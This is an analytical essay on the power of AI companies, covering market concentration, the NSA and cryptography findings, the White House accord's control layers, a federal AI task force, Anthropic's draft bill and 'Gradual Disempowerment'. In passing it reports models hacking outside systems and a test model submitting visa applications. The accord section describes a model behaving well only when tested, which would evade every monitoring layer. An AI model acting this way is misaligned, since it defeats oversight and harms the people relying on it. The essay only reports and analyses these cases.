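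Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) opposes control by any single party, whether a government, a "safety conscious" laboratory or the AI itself. It rejects some people's preference for letting one careful company win. The blog's author, Boaz Barak, is a computer scientist who joined OpenAI to work on safety. He accepts that the risks are real but points to the long history of governments using threats, some of them genuine, to take away people's freedoms. His employer would lose if Anthropic became the trusted monopolist, but his historical point doesn't depend on who employs him, and it applies equally to OpenAI.

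Quartz read Amodei's January essay as saying that nobody inside the AI race can be trusted to slow it down. If Amodei believes that, he can't trust himself to do it either. He may sincerely worry about the dangers and still decide, each time, that Anthropic needs the next model to keep its influence. Meanwhile, his pause on releases means only his own staff can use the company's strongest models.

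OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman's principles from April 2026 don't repeat the promise. They say only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival's values were good enough to trigger the older promise, and Altman is unlikely to decide that they are, because he finds his rivals' visions terrifying.

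## The power AI companies already hold, and who can limit it

An AI company can become very powerful without having superintelligence or getting far enough ahead to take control by itself. It can dominate a market, have information that a government needs, or sell a product that people trust to make their decisions.

### Power over a market

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index. If $s_i$ is company $i$'s share of sales in percent, the index is

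$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

A monopoly scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. US merger guidelines from 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three companies alone give

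$$40^2 + 27^2 + 21^2 = 2{,}770,$$

and the remaining 12% can add at most 144. These shares are a year old, but the market would have to change a lot to fall below 1,800.

A company may still face competition despite a high score. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI had 50% of this market in 2023 and lost nearly half of that share over the next two years. A company that can lose customers that quickly has to be careful about raising prices.

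Revenue figures are more recent, but OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The company says it is growing rapidly. In September, many outlets reported $70 billion. Sources later said this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). Anthropic said in April that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, and it has probably grown a good deal since.

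Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company, which keeps $30 and passes $70 to the AI company. The AI company can record $100 of revenue if it controls the service the customer is buying, and otherwise records $70. Both methods are legitimate, but comparing one company's $100 with another's $70 is misleading. If Anthropic's revenue were $70 billion, OpenAI would have 42% of the two companies' combined revenue using the lower figure for OpenAI and half using the higher one. The concentration index for the pair would be 5,139 or 5,000, so the accounting dispute affects who is ahead much more than how concentrated the market is.

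OpenAI also loses money. It had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). A company with a lot of market power could normally raise its prices until it made a profit. OpenAI may be keeping prices low to win customers it can charge more later, but cheap open-weight models would limit how much more.

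The index also leaves out ties between companies. It counts Google and Anthropic as independent, although Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips. If they acted as one company, the score would rise from 2,770 to 4,450. The score also depends on the market chosen. If Nvidia sells 80% of AI chips, its share alone adds 6,400 to the score for that market.

Competition law is the usual remedy. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked the US government to require its antitrust agencies to stop a few technology monopolies from taking over AI development. But the same law could hinder safety efforts, because rivals who agree to hold back their best models resemble a cartel restricting supply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed setting up a standards body together, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.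 Such a body would face less legal risk if a government supervised it.

### Power over governments

The cryptography findings of December 2026 gave OpenAI and Anthropic a more unusual kind of power. The companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, according to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

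According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had been talking to the Trump administration about this since the summer. They, and to a lesser extent Google, told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

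The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but found it unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It therefore remains uncertain whether the NSA made the request, although two news organisations reported it from their own sources.

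In their joint statement, the companies announced restrictions but no pause. They had limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Secrecy helps protect findings from theft but, unlike a pause, doesn't prevent new ones.

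The public learned very little. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. Nobody named an affected algorithm, so a bank that read both notices would not have known which of its systems were at risk.

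The government knew about the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them. US law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen discovers it, but it has no equivalent rule for cryptography. The NSA faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when university researchers began to publish serious work in the field. They eventually compromised by letting researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publication. The NSA probably knew more than the researchers it was trying to restrain back then, but that kind of advantage may no longer exist.

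But the government can limit what the companies release. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and broadly approves of how the government and the companies have cooperated. The Rupture Brief expresses more worry, because only two companies and the officials they consult now know where the internet's encryption fails.

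Secrecy makes sense while people are still replacing weak encryption. Secret reviews of models are harder to defend, since outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because the president dislikes the company that made it.

The industry has also shaped the rules it works under. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order giving the government 90 days to examine certain frontier models before release. He delayed it after objections from the industry and its allies, and the version he signed allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order still gave the government a review it had not had since early 2025. The companies' political influence also has limits. By October lawmakers had come to see AI leaders as a serious political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi,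 2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day he renamed AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
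2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, so a company that breaks one of these commitments faces no specific penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Existing law might still apply in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company would be taking a risk if it advertised an outside audit it never had, but probably not if the audit was just done badly.

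Four layers also give less protection than the number suggests. If each one independently missed a fifth of serious problems, all four together would miss only

$$0.2^4 = 0.0016,$$

or one problem in 625. But three of the four layers consist of people checking the original controls. If a model learns to behave well whenever it is being tested, the controls, the internal team and the auditor might all miss the problem for the same reason, and the board would receive three reassuring reports.

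Trump compared the accord to a constitution, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei signed but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which describes the accord as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, people at OpenAI noticed the danger, but no one there could make the executives listen. The board committee is therefore the most important of the four layers, and its value depends on who controls the board.

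### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). The vice president and Sacks are also members (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

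The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force ordered a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other incidents. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders told companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not say how they would respond.

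AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that supporters want the Force to prevent "overregulation". Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). He knows a successful example from his years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American stockbrokers answer to FINRA, a private organisation that can fine them or expel them from the business. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and the SEC supervises it. An AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked the rules.

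Distrust of AI companies makes it harder to win support for self-regulation. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to oversight is that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates from within it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also asked for laws. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require the people who evaluate models to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise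 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

A good argument for involving a court is that a president who could block any model on his own could use that power to punish companies he disliked or extract favours from them. National rules would also be simpler than fifty sets of state rules.

Requiring the risk to be imminent is a flaw in Anthropic's draft. In the cryptography case, OpenAI and Anthropic said their discoveries were not an immediate threat, and the three federal bodies agreed. A court applying the draft's standard would probably have refused to block the models involved, even though the NSA considered the discoveries a significant threat. The government would also have to prove its case with evidence held mostly by the company.

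In early December, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. They took this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested instead that the companies might want rules that protect their position and keep out new competitors.

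Anthropic may sincerely want some regulation but prefer a mild version when it writes the details. That fits its draft better than either of the other explanations does. A company that wanted to shut out small rivals would presumably ask for expensive licences, and one that didn't trust itself would give the government more power to stop it. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a similar pattern, with many proposals but no clear rules.

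### Decisions that people hand to AI

People can also give AI power by letting it decide things for them. Axios reported on 25 November, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

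Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because employees can hold a view that their chief executive rejects.

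Anthropic also replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That addresses the fear that Claude might seize power, but the employees were reportedly talking about people giving power away, which even a perfectly obedient AI would accept.

Amodei's distinction works well for a car. The passenger chooses the destination, a legislature writes the traffic laws, and a court can decide who pays for an accident. It works less well when a system performs the same task for millions of people. If an AI assesses every application for housing benefit in a country, for example, the way it interprets "low income" becomes the country's policy.

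Something like this has happened with much simpler software. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check for fraud. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and its demands for repayment ruined some of them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials were formally in charge throughout, so a promise to keep humans in charge means little unless they have the time, information and authority to overrule the system.

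Wang's and Altman's companies, like Anthropic, sell AI that makes decisions for its users. The leaders of all three could agree that humans must stay in charge and still disagree about whether an AI should approve loans or choose military targets.

### "Gradual Disempowerment"

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their society without any AI seizing power and without anyone deciding to surrender it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

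1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition will push institutions to use the substitute, even if their leaders would rather not.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and votes, laws and consumer choice will be too weak to make up for this.
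5. People will therefore lose influence, perhaps permanently.

A general strike illustrates the first and fourth steps. A strike can stop everything in a country where people do all the work, but only about 5% of output if they do 5% of the work, unless everything else depends on their tasks. Taxes work similarly. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, which gives the government a strong reason to care whether people have jobs. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have to care more about those companies.

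Oil states are a partial precedent. A ruler who can fund his government with oil revenue doesn't need to tax his subjects and often gives them little say in how they are governed. But Norway became rich from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil.

The main objection is that people would notice they were losing influence and tell their AI systems to prevent it. If the systems do what people want, it is not obvious why people would lose influence they want to keep. People can also have influence without doing much paid work. Pensioners, for example, own property, vote in large numbers and get a lot of attention from politicians.

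Kulveit and colleagues can reply that an AI which faithfully serves its owner doesn't solve problems that owners create together. Each company might prefer a world where people keep their jobs, but still replace its own staff because its rivals are doing so. A better AI adviser would only help it do that sooner. And pensioners live among younger people whose work the state needs and who expect to grow old themselves.

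The argument is convincing as a description of the pressures on institutions, but less so as a forecast. Its weakest step is the fourth, since people could pass laws or redistribute ownership before they lose the power to do so. But a slow change may never produce the kind of crisis that gets laws passed. Today's economy shows little sign of the process. Employees' pay has fallen below half of US income this year, but most of that decline probably has other causes.

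### Who controls the companies

Power over AI also depends on who can overrule the head of an AI company. OpenAI belongs partly to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of the shares when the company restructured in October 2025. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so it can formally stop a dangerous project or dismiss Altman. But the Foundation's board and the company's board had mostly the same members after the restructuring, which makes it less likely that one would challenge the other.

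Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the directors. This should make it easier for the board to put safety before profit. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Those powers are therefore most secure when the trustees don't do anything that most investors strongly oppose.

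Meta has no such body, and Mark Zuckerberg controls it through shares that carry ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction $f$ of all shares, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder's share of the votes is

$$\frac{10f}{10f + (1-f)}.$$

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares to hold a majority of the votes. Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta, which gives him about 61% of the votes. Elon Musk had about 79% of the votes at SpaceX, according to filings from before it bought xAI.

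Founder control has one advantage for safety, because a founder who wanted to delay a profitable model could ignore angry shareholders. But no shareholder vote could stop Zuckerberg or Musk from releasing a dangerous one. The board committee that the White House accord calls for would answer to a board whose members the founder can replace.

The best test of these arrangements so far came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the staff could force his return because OpenAI could not operate without them. Employees could use the same threat to stop a chief executive from doing something reckless, though it will become less effective as AI takes over more of their work.
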